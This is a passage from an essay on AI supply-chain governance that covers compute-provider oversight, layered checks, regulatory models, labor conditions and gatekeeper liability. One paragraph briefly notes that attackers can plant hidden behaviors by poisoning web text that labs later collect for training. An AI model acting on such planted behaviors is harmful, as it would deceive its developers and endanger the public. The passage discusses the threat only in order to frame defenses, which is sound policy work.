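A developer that hides a training run will not report itself, so this danger meets Kraakman's first condition. The compute provider, unlike the chip seller, can watch the run and end it. But Heim and colleagues found that, without access to the customer's code and data, a provider cannot verify what data a run uses or whether the customer performed a particular safety test. It can tell a regulator that someone is training a large model, but the regulator then has to find out whether the model is dangerous. If the provider stops an honest customer's run by mistake, the customer loses weeks of work, and if it misses a dangerous run, third parties are harmed. Because the provider bears little of either harm, the law has to give it a reason to avoid both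 mistakes.

Control over misuse of a released model depends on how people get the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers sees each request and can refuse it. Judging requests is difficult, though, because an attacker and a defender may ask the same question about a security flaw. A developer that lets people download the model loses this control on release, so most of its duty falls before then. A refused user can also switch to a downloadable model, so a refusal only denies them whatever the refused model can do beyond the best downloadable one. That difference shrinks whenever someone releases a stronger downloadable model.

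For training data, Kraakman's second condition is only partly met. A lab already wants accurate labels, because bad ones make its product worse, so there is less need for the law to enforce ordinary quality. This is less true of deliberately planted hidden behaviors, which may not show up in the lab's own tests but could harm the public. The contractor and the lab each hold evidence that the other lacks, so neither can replace the other's checks. A lab can protect its own model even if its rivals do nothing. But an attacker can bypass every labeling contractor by planting text on websites that the lab will later collect, so the lab has to examine the finished model too.

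An integrator is usually more than a gatekeeper because it makes the product that fails. It chose the product's purpose, connected its parts and can delay the launch, so it is usually also the least-cost avoider. The deployer is next best placed to prevent harm because it sees the results in daily use. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, observe that end users tend to be the most exposed to risk, the least informed and the least able to control it. That is a strong reason not to let a firm pass its safety duty to customers through a disclaimer.

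### Checks in layers

No single actor passes all five tests for any of these dangers, so it makes sense to use several checks in a row. Suppose a barred buyer has to get past three checks, each of which misses half of bad cases. If the checks are independent, the share that gets through is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5%.

If all three checks rely on the same declaration, such as one statement of who owns the company, a false statement that gets past the first check also gets past the other two. Together, the three checks then let through 50%, the same as one check alone.

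Real checks usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose 30% of bad cases come with forged papers good enough to fool everyone, and each check still misses half of all bad cases. Each check must then miss 20 of the other 70 cases in every hundred, or about 29% of them. Three checks let through

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.29³ ≈ 0.32, or 32%.

Ten more checks of the same kind could not bring this below 30%, but a check that uses different evidence could. If a chip seller and a cloud company both read the same company register, their two checks are worth little more than one. Faking a chip's response time, the activity of the machines, a visit to the building and a bank's records of who pays the bills all at once is harder.

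How the checks are arranged matters as much as how many there are. Having to pass several checks in a row makes evasion harder, whereas competing sellers, as in the market for rented computing power, give the evader more chances to get through.

Extra layers also multiply errors against honest customers. If each of three independent checks wrongly stops 5% of them, about 14% run into trouble somewhere:

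1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14.

Later checks should therefore lead to questions before a refusal, as red flags do in chip sales.

### Four views of where duties belong

Cen and colleagues observe that control over resources is concentrated at the top of the AI supply chain, while uses and risks are spreading quickly at the bottom. This helps explain why experts disagree about whether to regulate the top, where the power is, or the bottom, where the harm occurs.

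Heim and colleagues think compute providers should have legal obligations, in addition to the rules for AI developers. Large computing clusters are hard to hide and relatively few companies own them, so regulating these providers is a good way to stop harmful activity. For the largest clusters, it also requires few firms to comply.

Oversight based on training compute is vulnerable to methods that improve a model without much computing power. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) cite research on improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a search engine or having it choose between several draft answers. Most of these techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original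 training. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore do some tasks as well as one trained with 10²⁶, although the cloud provider would have billed for barely more than 2 × 10²⁵.

Defenders of compute governance can answer that total computing power still shows which companies are likely to be ahead, because the largest developers apply the same techniques to stronger models. But a criminal needs only a model good enough for the crime.

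One approach is to regulate frontier developers first. California's SB 53 does this by placing its duties on large frontier developers. Williams and colleagues hold a moderate version of this view, that rules for the original developers are necessary and should include measures against dangerous modifications. These developers are few, have money and expertise, and can build safeguards into a model before thousands of other firms adapt it.

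But a developer cannot foresee every modification. A developer that is legally responsible for all of them may forbid useful changes along with dangerous ones, and once it publishes the model, it can no longer prevent any. Williams and colleagues accept these limits and recommend voluntary guidance for everyone. They would impose duties on a modifier if the change is likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level and the duty would meaningfully reduce that risk.

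They also report that verifiable cases of real-world harm from modified models were surprisingly scarce in early 2025. This somewhat supports waiting, but they think the scarcity may partly reflect how hard it is to prove that a modification caused the harm. Waiting is safer if regulators collect incident reports while they wait, since otherwise they may find few cases only because nobody is looking.

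Some argue that interventions work best with deployers and sector regulators because safety depends on the setting, and a medical regulator, for example, understands a misdiagnosis better than an AI agency does. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) describes the safety of general models as a tributary of safety in use, though also "a river in its own right". It proposes linked safety arguments, each with its own evidence: one for the general model, one for the model as adapted to a purpose such as recommending a treatment, and one for the whole system around it. National AI regulators would share their knowledge of general models with sector regulators. Reed and colleagues similarly propose leaving the main responsibility with the regulated user, such as a bank.

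A hospital regulator has no authority over a hidden training run. Weak rules for the last firm in the chain can also make the product less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a mathematical model of two companies. A model maker invests in safety first, and then a specialist adds more for a particular use. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

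In their simplest example, all prices and costs are set to 1. If the companies share the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 to safety on an arbitrary scale, for a total of 0.5, and each earns a profit of 0.1875. If a regulator then requires the specialist's product to have a safety level of at least 0.38, the model maker does better, by the same formulas, by adding nothing. The specialist has to reach 0.38 to sell the product, and the model maker's half of the revenue, 0.19, is slightly more than its old profit. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.38, and the specialist pays for all of it.

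Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule has this effect in every version of this simple game where the companies share revenue. The effect disappears if the rule requires at least as much safety as the companies would have reached without it. Regulating both companies can work better still. With minimums of 0.5 for the model maker and 1 for the finished product, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25, because neither has to worry that the other will cut back.

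The game assumes that everyone complies, that the specialist can make up for whatever the model maker leaves out, and, in this version, that customers pay only for safety. Real integrators often cannot fix a fault in the underlying model, so a careless model maker could do more damage than in the game, or a strict rule could leave the specialist with nothing it can legally sell. The exact figures have no practical meaning, but the incentive is realistic. A regulator that sets standards for medical chatbots should also require model makers to show what they contributed.

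Some labor scholars focus first on the company that orders the work, because of its purchasing power. In *The Fissured Workplace* (2014), the economist David Weil argued that large companies had handed jobs to contractors while keeping control over standards and prices, so enforcement should start with those companies. AWU-CWA and TechEquity apply similar reasoning to AI when they ask for tech companies to be joint employers of data workers.

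A buyer that profits from low prices has little reason to use its power to help workers, and promises of good conduct are easy to make. A binding agreement like the one in the garment trade is a partial answer. After a factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing brands signed a binding agreement with unions. They accepted independent inspections and arbitration, and promised to negotiate terms that would let factories afford repairs. A similar agreement could bind AI labs to pay for decent conditions in data labeling, though inspections would be harder because many labelers work at home.

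Purchasing power also works only on suppliers that need the buyer. A lab can pressure a labeling contractor, but few customers can pressure a lab or Nvidia. This approach therefore suits labor conditions and data quality much better than hidden training or misuse. Governments are an exception because they buy a lot and can legislate. A health ministry could refuse to buy any chatbot whose maker does not share its test results, and smaller buyers would benefit from the same documents.

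### What strong chokepoints cost

The risk that a cloud company will use customer checks against its rivals is one example of a wider problem with private enforcement. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes how American regulators have made private firms act as public enforcers. The firms write contracts that let them inspect other companies, then pressure or punish those that break the rules. This extends the reach of regulators with small budgets, but Van Loo warns that a poorly designed system gives firms broad authority without accountability.

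Firms also become overcautious if the law punishes them only for missing dangers. American copyright law protects online platforms from liability if they remove infringing material when they learn of it. Spier and Van Loo report that YouTube took more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, over 99% of them automated, and that the vast majority led to removal. They conclude that large-scale monitoring is practical, but note that other commentators think platforms also remove lawful material to protect themselves. An AI supplier may face less resistance to overblocking than YouTube, because when it rejects a start-up, no public page disappears for other people to notice.

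Small customers are likely to suffer first, because the supplier loses little by refusing them. Alzola (2017), in *Beware of the Watchdog*, notes that after the United States tightened its rules for auditors in 2002, some small public companies found it harder to hire or keep one of the four largest audit firms. Besides allowing quick appeals, a regulator could require suppliers to give a reason for each refusal and penalize unjustified refusals. It could also protect suppliers from liability if they followed a set procedure honestly, even when a bad customer got through.

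The law should also avoid punishing firms for checking. Zittrain describes two American defamation cases from the 1990s. In one, a court treated the online service CompuServe as a passive distributor and found it not liable. In the other, a court held its rival Prodigy to a stricter standard because Prodigy screened its message boards. The rulings gave services a reason to screen less, and in 1996 Congress changed the law. Similarly, a model host should not become liable for every other fault in uploaded files because it scans them for malicious code.

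A strong chokepoint also gives customers a reason to find another supplier. Heim and colleagues think that compute rules will succeed only if many countries adopt them, because otherwise AI work will move to places with less oversight. Customers who move may still get less computing power. If a foreign cloud charges twice as much, a fixed budget buys half as much. But the first country also loses its records of those customers, so investigators have less evidence after an incident. That loss matters more when the duty is meant to show who is training what than when it is meant to slow a rival government down.

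Technology can also remove the middleman. Zittrain's example is Grokster, whose software let people share music files directly with one another. The company lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but this had no practical effect on the use of such software, and newer programs had no central service that a court could shut down. Zittrain expected regulators to next ask software developers to build controls into their programs. A downloadable AI model similarly removes the company that would have read each request. Proposals to build location checks into chips would likewise shift control from the service to the product.

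If every firm in the chain has a share of the responsibility, each can assume that another will catch the problem. Suppose each of the three independent checks described earlier becomes less careful for this reason and misses 80% of bad cases instead of half. Together they let through

0.8³ ≈ 0.51, or 51%,

which is slightly worse than one check that does its job. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, describes a similar weakness in finance, where several law firms, banks and accountants work on the same deal and their duties leave both gaps and overlaps. The gatekeepers also depend on fees from the clients they are supposed to watch.

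Tuch examines a proposal to give gatekeepers immunity in return for reporting their suspicions to a regulator. If the immunity is narrow, a bank that reports a suspicion may increase its own liability, because the report proves that the bank saw a warning sign. If the immunity is broad, the bank can file a report and stop checking. A reporting duty for cloud companies would raise the same problem. One solution is to protect a company for making the report but not for what it does afterward. A company that reports a suspicious customer and then sells that customer ten times as many chips without asking further questions should still be liable.

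Tuch supports the proposal and suggests extending it so that gatekeepers on the same deal pool their information, because each may know too little to suspect anything. The law can limit dilution further by making one firm mainly responsible for each danger and giving the others specific supporting duties. This is easier to enforce than a general duty on everyone to be careful. The division of tasks for the refund agent follows this pattern, with the integrator in the lead.

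Supporting firms need a way to trace a fault. Sheh and Geappen point to food labeling, where a manufacturer records the batch number of every ingredient. If an ingredient is contaminated, its supplier can warn every other manufacturer that received the same batch. An AI product could carry a similar list of its model version, fine-tuning data, retrieved documents and outside services. If an integrator traced a dangerous answer to a batch of training data, the contractor that supplied the data could notify every lab that bought it, and each lab could notify the integrators that use the affected models.
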